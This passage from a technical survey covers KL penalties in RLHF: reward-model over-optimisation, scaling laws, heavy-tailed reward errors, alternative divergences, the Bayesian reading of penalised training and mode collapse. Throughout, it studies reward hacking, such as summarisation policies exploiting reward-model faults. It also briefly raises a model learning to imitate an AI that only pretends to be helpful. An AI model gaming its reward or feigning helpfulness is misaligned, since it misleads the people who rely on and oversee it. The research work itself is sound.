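Halving β multiplied the divergence by five. We would expect a steep rise from the formula for π*. If rewards under the reference were normally distributed, halving β would quadruple the divergence of π*. A small change in β can therefore move the policy a long way, so the resulting divergence is more informative to report than β.

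Labellers compared summaries from a range of policies with the human-written ones. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their choices.

The paper includes summaries from a policy 250 nats from its reference. Over 48 tokens, that is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token is about 180 times more likely under the policy than under the reference. One user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Other summaries follow the same template, in which somebody is stubborn despite a "reasonable compromise offer", this is "negatively effecting" something, and the writer ends by swearing and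 begging for help.

Stiennon and colleagues noted that these summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The shared template shows that the policy had lost variety in its phrasing, but its content still depended on the post. OpenAI's unpenalised sentiment policy of 2019 had ignored its input completely. The difference may come from the reward, since a summary has to match its post to score well, while positive text can score well whatever the input.

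Some of the template may come from identifiable faults in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tested their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose users aren't asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a human-written summary raised its score about two-thirds of the time. Most of the training posts came from forums about relationships or advice, where such an ending is often appropriate. The pleas for help look like an exaggerated form of this error, although nobody tested the connection. The reward model also undervalued brevity. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 64% of the time.

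This is strong evidence that over-optimisation happens in RLHF, because people judged the summaries, but weaker evidence that the penalty prevents it. Lowering β weakens the penalty and also lets the policy move further from the reference, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It supports the claim that distance from the reference predicts over-optimisation. Testing whether penalising distance prevents over-optimisation would require comparing a penalised policy with an unpenalised one that stopped at the same distance.

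No single distance is safe for every reward model. With β = 0.05, the smaller final policy ended 18.0 nats from the reference and the larger one 14.0. People preferred the smaller one's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. Its reward model had been trained on additional comparisons, about 4,700 of which included summaries from the policy at 19.0 nats. New data from distant policies probably made the scores reliable over a wider range.

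### Moving away from the reference by selection

Best-of-N sampling also moves a policy away from the reference, but without any training. The reference generates N texts, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N optimizes more strongly against the reward model, as a smaller β does in reinforcement learning.

The divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the reference's texts that score below a given text. For a random text, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N texts, high values are more likely, and the probability density at u is N·u^(N−1) times what it was. The log-ratio of the chosen text is therefore log N + (N−1)·log u. The average of log u for the best of N is −1/N, which gives

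KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. It is 1.2 nats for 8 samples and 5.2 for 512. Matching the 19 nats of the most distant policy in the table would take about 485 million samples per post.

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. Suppose the reference can produce only two texts, each with probability 0.5. The best of 64 samples is then almost certainly the better text, and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. The formula gives 3.2 nats for N = 64. When samples can tie, the formula is only an upper bound, and it can be far too high if a few texts hold much of the reference's probability, as they may for short answers or low temperatures. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes estimators that also use the chosen text's probability under the reference. The simplest gives the correct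 0.69 here, but it overestimates by almost 1 nat for very improbable texts. The paper's main proposal is designed to correct this error.

Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when their average reward was the same, but PPO had moved further from the supervised model. Best-of-N changes the probability of a text only according to its score, whereas PPO changes the network's parameters, which can also alter wording that has no effect on the reward. A given KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods.

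### Distance as a predictor

Collecting enough human judgements to map these curves in detail is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

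In both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while optimisation continued. Gao and colleagues fitted the change in gold reward with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-N: R = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly errors in the proxy erode it. The formulas imply that best-of-N loses its whole gain at four times the divergence where the gold reward peaked, and that reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. If a policy trained with reinforcement learning had its highest gold reward at 10 nats, it would be back to its starting reward at about 74 nats.

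The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same divergence, which suggests that the usable distance depends mainly on the reward model.

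Simple noise would not produce this fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, and both followed normal distributions with equal variance, then on average half of any increase in the proxy score would be an increase in the gold score, which would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to texts outside the proxy's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy could go on rewarding length after it had stopped being useful. Errors of this kind are the argument for a reward-model trust region. The evidence here is indirect, because the researchers inferred the cause from the shape of the curves. They also warned that reward models may resemble one another too closely for a gold model to stand in for people.

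The same overoptimisation curve appears in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy directly on the comparisons, using an objective derived from the penalised reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's text to a human answer. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

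Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. They assumed that the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They then proved that a policy K nats from the reference, using M comparisons, can gain at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

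where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At 3.2 nats, the distance limit is about 2.5σ. The best of 64 random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.3σ above the mean, so selection comes close to it. The data limit grows very slowly. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful distance by only about 2.3 nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly in proportion to √log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this law explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth in proportion to log M and 57% for growth in proportion to M. That result hardly distinguishes between the two logarithmic laws, but √log M fitted the larger proxies better when labels were noiseless.

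The experiments confirm that more data helps, with sharply diminishing returns, but they are less conclusive about how far to train. Instead of training policies, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples, which reaches about 8 nats, and reweighted the same samples by exp(r/β) to approximate π*. The theory also fits a plateau better than a decline. Its proof uses a proxy that gives the best possible estimate of each reward from the data, and optimising such an estimate more strongly never lowers the expected true reward. Quality falls only if a real reward model makes worse errors than this proxy does.

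### Penalising distance and stopping early

Gao and colleagues also made the comparison that the 2020 experiment lacked. They trained policies with several values of β, including zero, and plotted gold reward against divergence from the starting model. At a given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had about the same gold reward as those trained without one. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on quality resembled that of stopping early.

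The penalised policies did reach a higher proxy reward at the same distance, as expected, because the penalty discourages changes that increase the divergence without increasing the reward. Ziegler and colleagues had seen how far a policy could fall short of the best reward available at its distance, and a penalty should narrow that gap. The penalty made the policy more efficient at raising the proxy reward, including the part that was wrong, but in these runs the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward.

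This is the most direct evidence against the claim that the penalty prevents over-optimisation in a way that early stopping could not. It comes from a single pairing of model sizes, a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each, and the researchers warned that it could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limited each update, so even the runs with β = 0 had some restraint. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments, so most of their reinforcement-learning curves come from policies trained with no explicit pull towards the reference.

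The result is compatible with OpenAI's 2019 run that ended in gibberish, because nobody stopped that run before the model had moved far from the pretrained one. The penalty is still useful in practice, because a run with a suitable β can settle at a given distance from the pretrained model instead of passing through it, which makes its quality depend less on exactly when training stops. Choosing either β or a stopping point requires some measure of true quality, because the proxy reward continues to rise after quality has begun to fall.

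Later experiments are more favourable to penalised training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares several ways of restraining a policy and tunes the strength of each. With a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose from 12.8% to 16.9% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 26.3% to 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Unrestrained training usually improved only modestly on the starting model. These results would count against the early-stopping explanation only if the unrestrained runs had also stopped at their best point.

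In the same experiments, gradient regularisation, which favours solutions where the training gradient is small, worked better than the KL penalty when used in its place. Its advantage was largest with weak reward models, where protection against errors should matter most.

### Errors that cost few nats

A KL penalty depends on how much a policy shifts probability, regardless of how much reward the shift gains. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that some reward errors are large enough to make the penalty almost irrelevant. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

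Their argument depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a policy copies the reference most of the time but produces texts with errors above t with probability 10/t. Since each of these errors is at least t, they add about 10 or more to the average reward. The table gives the approximate KL cost when the chance of an error above t under the reference is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e^−t, which is light-tailed:

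| Error threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain in reward with less and less KL by favoring rarer and more extreme errors. It can therefore have an enormous reward while remaining almost identical to the reference, and its texts may be no better than the reference's. The total weight Z in the formula for π* is then infinite, so no best policy exists. With light-tailed errors, a policy cannot gain so much reward while staying so close to the reference. Kwa and colleagues proved that if light-tailed errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, lowering β towards zero raises the true quality of π* without limit.

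To see which case applies, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring sequences and found none that a policy could exploit at a small KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

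The available evidence makes heavy-tailed errors an unlikely explanation for the over-optimisation seen in ordinary RLHF, though samples and searches can miss rare texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues instead pointed to dependence between error and quality, meaning that the features that earn undeserved reward may also make a text worse. The summaries at 250 nats fit this explanation, since the phrases that the reward model apparently overrated also made the summaries bad.

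This kind of dependence makes the penalty fail even when no scores are extreme. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows this with the formula for π*. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the ratio of their probabilities under π* is exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), which depends only on the reward model's scores and β. At β = 0.05, the value in OpenAI's main summarisation runs, wrongly scoring the worse output one point higher makes it about 485 million times as likely as the better one. Trained policies are usually well short of π*, but training pushes them toward it. The penalty can help with an error only when the overrated text is also unlikely under the reference.

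### Other measures of distance

If KL penalizes large changes in probability too lightly, a different measure might penalize them more. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proposed the chi-squared divergence in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). As a penalty, it amounts to averaging the ratio π/π₀ over the policy's texts, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio.

An example shows why the ratio matters. Suppose a group of texts has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, and the reward model overrates them by 100 points but scores everything else correctly. Its root-mean-square error on the reference's texts is only 0.1, so a test on ordinary samples would probably find nothing wrong. If a policy produces these texts 10% of the time, the average error in its reward is 10 points. The KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, but the average of π/π₀ over the policy's texts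 is about 10,000.

The average error under a policy is at most the root-mean-square error on the reference's texts multiplied by the square root of this average ratio. Here the limit is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the actual error. The chi-squared penalty therefore measures how far accuracy on the reference's texts carries over to the policy, as a trust region for the reward model requires. KL gives no comparable guarantee for errors of this kind.

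Huang and colleagues combined the two penalties. With the KL penalty alone, π* can make a text at most about exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference does, where R is the range of the rewards. With the mixed penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. In the earlier example of three texts, a reward of 4 raised the rare text's probability from 0.01 to 0.32 at β = 1. With the mixed penalty at the same β, its probability would be 0.036.

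That helps if the reward of 4 is a mistake and hurts if it is correct, because the penalty is the same in both cases. The same value of β also restrains the policy more in the mixed version, so the two figures don't compare equally cautious methods. The theoretical argument for the chi-squared term is that it adds caution where the data are thin. Huang and colleagues proved that their algorithm can compete with any policy whose texts the comparison data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Methods that use only KL lack this guarantee in general. However, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities the researcher doesn't know.

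According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) showed that a KL penalty on an agent's choices of action can be ineffective, and proposed comparing how often the agent visits each state instead. In a game or a traffic simulation, a small change in actions can lead to very different states. The distinction matters less for text, where the sequence of tokens is itself the final state. Kwa and colleagues also noted that their heavy-tail result applies to KL penalties on both states and actions.

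*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead measures how far the policy moves in the reward model's internal representation. According to the paper, the token-level KL penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but also restricts harmless changes. Two summaries can use different words but have similar representations in the reward model, so a distance based on token probabilities overstates the risk of reward hacking.

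All these penalties leave the reward unchanged. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises the KL penalty for this, calling it a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it. The paper instead corrects the reward for its uncertainty before optimising it.

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy is a more direct fix. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate its value. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward should be b·d·log k higher than after a single round. Four rounds would add about 1.4·b·d. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add linearly, and left both assumptions for later experiments to test.

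## The penalty read as Bayesian inference

Researchers studying over-optimisation treated the penalty as a restraint and asked how far a policy could safely move from the reference model. In 2022, several researchers argued that the penalty also determines the target of training. In their account, the reference model is a prior belief about which texts to produce, and the reward is evidence. The target is the posterior, the belief that results from combining the two with Bayes' rule.

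### From an optimum to an explicit target

The formula for the best policy, π* ∝ π₀·exp(r/β), was published before anyone interpreted RLHF as Bayesian inference. Control theorists had already derived it. Ziegler and colleagues stated it in 2019, but only briefly and without a reference or derivation, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues noted in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022).

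Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman worked in the opposite direction in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021). They wrote down the distribution of texts they wanted, then trained a model to match it. This let them set conditions on the output as a whole, such as requiring half of all texts to mention a woman. They couldn't have set this condition with a reward that scores each text separately, because whether the next text should mention a woman depends on how many of the others do. Among the distributions that met the condition, they chose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model.

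Suppose 20% of the reference model's texts mention a woman, and the target distribution raises this to 50%. It makes each of these texts 2.5 times as likely and multiplies the probability of every other text by 0.625. The relative probabilities of texts within each group stay the same, and the target's KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.22 nats.

Their training method minimises forward KL, which averages over the target distribution. Nobody can sample from the target directly, so the program samples from the policy and weights each text by the ratio of its target probability to its policy probability. A text that is three times as likely under the target as under the policy gets a weight of 3. Korbak and colleagues improved the method by subtracting a baseline, which in effect subtracts 1 from this ratio. An update then makes a text more likely only if the policy gives it a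 lower probability than the target does. In their experiments, this change met the conditions more closely, needed fewer samples and kept training stable with small batches.

The same paper proves that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from π*. Training with the KL penalty therefore also fits the policy to a target, which researchers specify only indirectly, through the reward and β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) developed this equivalence into an argument about what RLHF does.

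### The reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the possibilities are texts, and the evidence is the imaginary event that the text is "optimal". Korbak and colleagues set the probability of this event for a text x at exp(r(x)/β). A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be above zero. If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting it from all of them makes them zero or less and leaves π* unchanged.

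In rejection sampling, a program draws texts from the reference model and accepts each one with probability exp(r(x)/β). The share it accepts is Z, and the accepted texts have the distribution π₀·exp(r/β)/Z, which is π*. So π* is exactly the reference model conditioned on acceptance.

For example, suppose 70% of the reference model's replies to an angry customer are polite and 30% are rude. A reader finds a polite reply inoffensive with probability 0.99 and a rude one with probability 0.10, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. At β = 1, the reader accepts 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693 of all replies that are polite and 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 that are rude. These add up to Z = 0.723, so rude replies make up 4% of the accepted replies. At β = 0.5, the likelihoods are squared, as if two independent readers both had to approve, and the share of rude replies falls to 0.4%.

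A language model has far too many possible texts for this calculation. Variational inference is a standard way around the problem. It takes a distribution that a program can adjust, here the policy π, and raises a lower bound on log Z, the log-probability of the evidence. Multiplying and dividing each term of Z by π(x) gives

log Z = log Σ π(x)·[π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / π(x)]

The sum is now an average over the policy's texts. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

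log Z ≥ Σ π(x)·log[π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / π(x)]

The right-hand side equals the average of r/β minus KL(π‖π₀), which is the penalised reward J(π) divided by β. To find the gap between the two sides, replace π₀·exp(r/β) with Z·π*. The right-hand side becomes log Z − KL(π‖π*), and multiplying by β gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Rearranging the objective gave the same equation in the control-theory section. The new derivation also gives the objective a statistical interpretation. J/β is the evidence lower bound, and raising it brings the policy closer to the posterior.

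Korbak and colleagues write that J is proportional to −KL(π‖π*), but the relation also includes the constant β·log Z, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes explicit. The constant does not affect which policy is best, but because of it the penalised reward alone does not show how far a policy is from π*. In the example at β = 1, going from the untrained policy to the best possible one only roughly halves the size of the penalised reward, from −0.70 to −0.32, while the divergence from π* falls from 0.37 nats to zero. Z also changes with β, so penalised rewards from runs with different coefficients don't show which policy is closer to its own target.

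The equation also shows how far a trained policy may be from the posterior. A policy whose penalised reward is 0.5 below the maximum is 0.5/β nats from π*, which is 0.5 nats at β = 1 but 10 nats at OpenAI's 2020 setting of 0.05. When β is small, a policy can come close to the maximum penalised reward and still approximate the posterior poorly.

### Collapse under a perfect reward

Korbak and colleagues first argue that maximising reward without a penalty is the wrong goal for a language model, however good the reward is. The average reward is highest when the policy produces only the text with the highest reward. Suppose two texts are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. The best unpenalised policy never produces the second text. With a penalty at β = 0.1, the best policy produces the two texts in a ratio of about 52 to 48. Korbak and colleagues use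 the term "distribution collapse" for the unpenalised outcome.

They distinguish collapse from two familiar problems, reward hacking and insufficient exploration. Collapse is a property of the optimum, so it can occur even when the reward matches human preferences exactly and the program has tried every possible text. As evidence that it happens in practice, they cite repetitive or less fluent output in studies of translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. Reward hacking could also explain these observations unless the reward was known to be right.

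In a cleaner case, Khalifa and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other. The model ended up mentioning Paris as often as it could, although one mention was enough for the full reward.

That result doesn't follow from the optimum alone. Infinitely many texts contain "Paris", and any mixture of them earns the maximum reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this as a flat objective, because always giving the same correct answer scores as well as giving every correct answer in its original proportion. Repeating the word probably made texts less likely to omit it, which helped early in training. Once every text contained the word, the reward did nothing to restore the policy's variety.

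Whether collapse is harmful depends on the use. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one might want only the best output, but reply that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples. For open-ended writing, they assume that nobody would want the same text every time, even the best one. But if people also want variety, a reward that scores each text on its own does not capture everything they want, so the reward in this argument is perfect only in a narrow sense.

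### Choosing a target and approximating it

The Bayesian reading divides the work into two steps. Researchers first define the target distribution, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling, and then find a way to produce texts from it, which they call inference. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define the target. If a chatbot must never curse, the target can give curses a probability of zero and leave the proportions of all other texts unchanged. (The paper's printed definition of this filter has the 1 and the 0 the wrong way round.)

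Training is likewise only one way to approximate a target distribution. A program can also leave the model unchanged and discard samples until an acceptable one appears. So researchers could in principle check whether a target is good before training a model to approximate it.

The division also separates two causes of a bad policy. Over-optimisation is mostly a fault in the target, because the reward model overrates some texts and a better training algorithm would produce more of them. When Ziegler and colleagues' policies fell short of the best reward available at their distance from the reference, the fault was in the approximation.

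Hwang and colleagues used the division to improve agents built on proprietary models whose parameters they could not change. Their method runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At certain steps, a separately trained network estimates how much reward each attempt will earn, and the program randomly drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. With enough attempts, the result approaches a sample from π*. On a shopping website, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, the method beat prompting alone. Given enough computation, it also beat agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

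This shows that the inference step can be separated from training in practice. It is weaker evidence that the agents behaved like the posterior, because the network predicts average reward instead of the soft value the theory requires, and the program keeps only the best attempt, discarding the rest of the distribution.

### A double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the divergence, not the maximisation of reward, explains the success of RLHF. They borrow a form of argument from neuropsychology called a double dissociation, in which two patients with opposite impairments show that two abilities are separate. In this case, reinforcement learning degenerates without a divergence term, while minimising a divergence works without reinforcement learning, as in Khalifa and colleagues' method or ordinary supervised training.

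The second half of the argument removes the reinforcement-learning objective but keeps the preference. Khalifa and colleagues' target distribution includes the condition they wanted the texts to meet, much as π* includes the reward. Minimising only the divergence from the reference model would leave the model unchanged, so the comparison can't show that the reward contributes little.

The two descriptions are also largely interchangeable. Any target distribution that the reference could in principle produce is the π* when the reward is β times the logarithm of the target probability over the reference probability. In the example where 20% of texts mention a woman, a bonus of β·ln 4 for each of those texts gives the same half-and-half target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives a reward of this kind, with which penalised reinforcement learning exactly recovers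 a chosen mixture of two bell curves. This is hard in practice because calculating the bonus requires knowing the 20% in advance.

Korbak and colleagues accept that the reinforcement-learning description is correct for the right reward, but object that it doesn't explain why the particular terms log π₀ and −log π should be added. The Bayesian derivation explains this, but only once the likelihood is set to exp(r/β). They acknowledge that this choice is a convention with alternatives, and a different likelihood would lead to a different objective.

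The first half of the argument is too general. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the reference model, policies trained without a penalty had about the same true quality as policies trained with one. RLHF Book's lecture on regularisation notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty because it slowed learning. It is more accurate to say that unpenalised training degenerates if it runs long enough against a reward that permits it.

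The effect of minimising a KL divergence can also depend on its direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a case where penalised reinforcement learning, which minimises reverse KL, preserves more of what a model knew than supervised training, which minimises forward KL, although one might expect the opposite. Forward KL pulls probability away from the old abilities to cover the new data, while reverse KL can shift one part of the distribution and leave the others alone.

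### Replies on the Alignment Forum

Korbak posted a version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where other researchers disputed what the penalty is for.

One commenter agreed that separating the target from the approximation was valuable but rejected the case against collapse. The commenter argued that, in practice, training should often aim for a deterministic policy, because the best action is not random. Someone who needs ten different attempts at a problem could reward each one for solving it given that the earlier ones failed, which would automatically make similar attempts less valuable. To the commenter, staying near the distribution of web text seemed "more of a hack" than stating such goals directly. The commenter valued the penalty for keeping the policy exploring and for slowing its changes so that the reward model could keep up.

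Korbak answered that web text may already roughly reflect human knowledge and values, so training only has to adjust what the model learned from it. The reward model would then need to be accurate only near that text. Korbak added that a good Bayesian should not trust a reward model without a prior anyway. This defence depends on the reward being unreliable, so it gives no reason to preserve variety when the reward is perfect, which was the case the commenter had challenged.

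Jacob Hilton, who had worked on over-optimisation with Gao, argued that while training moves the policy only slightly, any method that raises reward and controls the amount of change can probably be made to work. With well-tuned PPO, the penalty can be removed from the reward entirely, because PPO's own limit on each update controls how fast the policy changes. Korbak replied that such methods penalise KL implicitly and still amount to updating a prior. That is reasonable for a short run, but PPO limits each update relative to the current policy, so over a long run something else, such as early stopping, has to keep the policy near the prior.

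A third commenter disagreed with the first and wanted the trained model to be a true conditional distribution of the original one. The commenter argued that if people never learn to give good feedback on goals as complex as telling the truth, staying close to existing data protects against optimising bad feedback. For a model meant to predict the world, resembling the data is also itself the goal. Penalised training would then work like giving the predictor one more observation.

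Others objected that anyone who values diversity should include it in the objective, and that the shortest path through a maze is better than a spread over several short ones. Korbak thought much of the disagreement was about what a language model is supposed to be. Closeness to the original text may be useful only as a means for a system that makes decisions, but it may be valuable in itself for one that answers questions from human knowledge. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which description fits a given system.

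### The square-root pattern and the choice of β

The 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues lists two gaps in its account. One is that it can't explain a pattern Bai and colleagues had reported that year. During RLHF training, average reward rose approximately linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

The formula for π* supplies part of one. Suppose the rewards of the reference's texts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

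gain in reward = σ·√(2·KL)

If σ is 1, the gain is 2 at 2 nats, 4 at 8 nats and 6 at 18 nats. These gains are for the optimal policies at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues observed policies during a training run. The two would match if every update multiplied each text's probability by an exponential of its reward, because training would then produce the same series of distributions. PPO on a neural network does this only roughly, if at all, so the formula makes the pattern unsurprising but doesn't explain why real training follows it.

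The other gap is that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on β. Taken literally, it suggests β = 1 when scores come from the Bradley–Terry formula, because that value multiplies the relative odds of two texts by the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 73% prefer text A to text B, A becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to B as it was before. At β = 0.05, the same preference counts as much as twenty independent judgements that each favoured A by those odds. One reward model does not provide that much evidence, so practical values of β are hard to defend as measures of the strength of the evidence.

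For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, Dymetman offers the more interpretable option of specifying the desired success rate. Under π*, the odds of a right answer are the reference's odds multiplied by e^(1/β). If the reference is right 20% of the time, reaching 90% requires a factor of 36, or β = 0.28, and reaching 99% requires a factor of 396, or β = 0.17. Someone still has to decide which success rate justifies the loss of closeness to the reference.

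### Reading the formula backwards, and asking what the model is conditioned on

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the same formula but solves it for the reward:

r(x) = β·log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β·log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. When both texts answer the same prompt, they have the same Z, so the last term cancels. The policy can therefore act as its own reward model. Training adjusts the policy until its log-ratios against the reference predict which text people chose, and requires no separate reward model or sampling.

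Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy produces the preferred text twice as often as the reference model does and the rejected text half as often. The implied difference in reward is 0.1·ln 4, or about 0.14, which predicts that people choose the preferred text 53% of the time. Predicting 73% would take a gap of 10 nats between the two log-ratios. DPO's loss has no separate penalty term, but β and the reference model still determine how far the policy moves to fit a given preference. DPO needs only the formula for π*, so its success doesn't favour the Bayesian interpretation over any other.

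*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a series of essays on using language models as predictors, relies on the Bayesian interpretation of the penalty. If penalised training conditions a predictor on new evidence, a model rewarded for helpfulness might come to predict the output of a very helpful AI or of an AI pretending to be helpful, because both are consistent with the reward.

The formula implies that if two sources write texts with equal scores, π* keeps them in the same proportion as the reference, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference gives a helpful-looking text a 99% chance of being sincere. After exact conditioning on a reward that scores sincere and insincere texts equally, the chance is still 99%. This is a reason to want a true conditional, since it at least keeps the odds that the model learned from data. But the guarantee applies only to π*, and at a small β a trained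 policy can be many nats away from it.

### When the target itself lacks variety

Korbak and colleagues used the posterior to explain why penalised training keeps a model's output varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used it to explain why penalised training often fails to. They compared the probabilities of two texts under π*, where Z cancels:

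π*(x)/π*(y) = π₀(x)/π₀(y) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the reference's odds of the better text over the other by about 22,000. The target then puts almost all its probability on a single answer. Texts with equal rewards keep the reference's proportions, so if the reference produces one correct proof 900 times as often as another, the target does too. A policy that loses almost all its variety can therefore accurately solve the problem that researchers set.

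*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally for the opposite conclusion, that the policy cannot collapse, because if the reference gives every output a nonzero probability, so does π*. The premise is correct, but a nonzero probability can be as small as one in a billion, so the result does not guarantee useful variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the target. Their method takes one good answer that the reference often produces as an anchor and raises the reward of rarer good answers until all of them are equally likely under π*. In the example of the two proofs, the rarer one receives a bonus of β·ln 900, or 6.8β. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules. They also found that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does not solve the problem, because it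 defines yet another target, which can be just as narrow. (Khalifa and colleagues used forward KL differently, to measure the policy's distance from a target they had already chosen.)

A competing explanation is that the loss of variety comes from how the target is approximated, rather than from the target itself. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) used the reference model with its wrong answers removed as their target. They attribute the loss of variety to the mode-seeking tendency of reverse KL. Their method uses a family of divergences between reverse and forward KL, so a researcher can choose how much precision to trade for coverage. On a benchmark of computer-checked proofs, it covered more problems than any earlier method they compared. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes a similar approach and approximates forward KL.

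Dymetman, a co-author of Kruszewski's paper, shows how the approximation can go wrong. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the same filtered model. But a neural network gives every answer some probability, so it can never match the filter exactly, and it has to choose among imperfect policies. Dymetman's toy example has three right answers, A to C, and two wrong ones, D and E:

| Policy | A | B | C | D (wrong) | E (wrong) | KL from reference (nats) |
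|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
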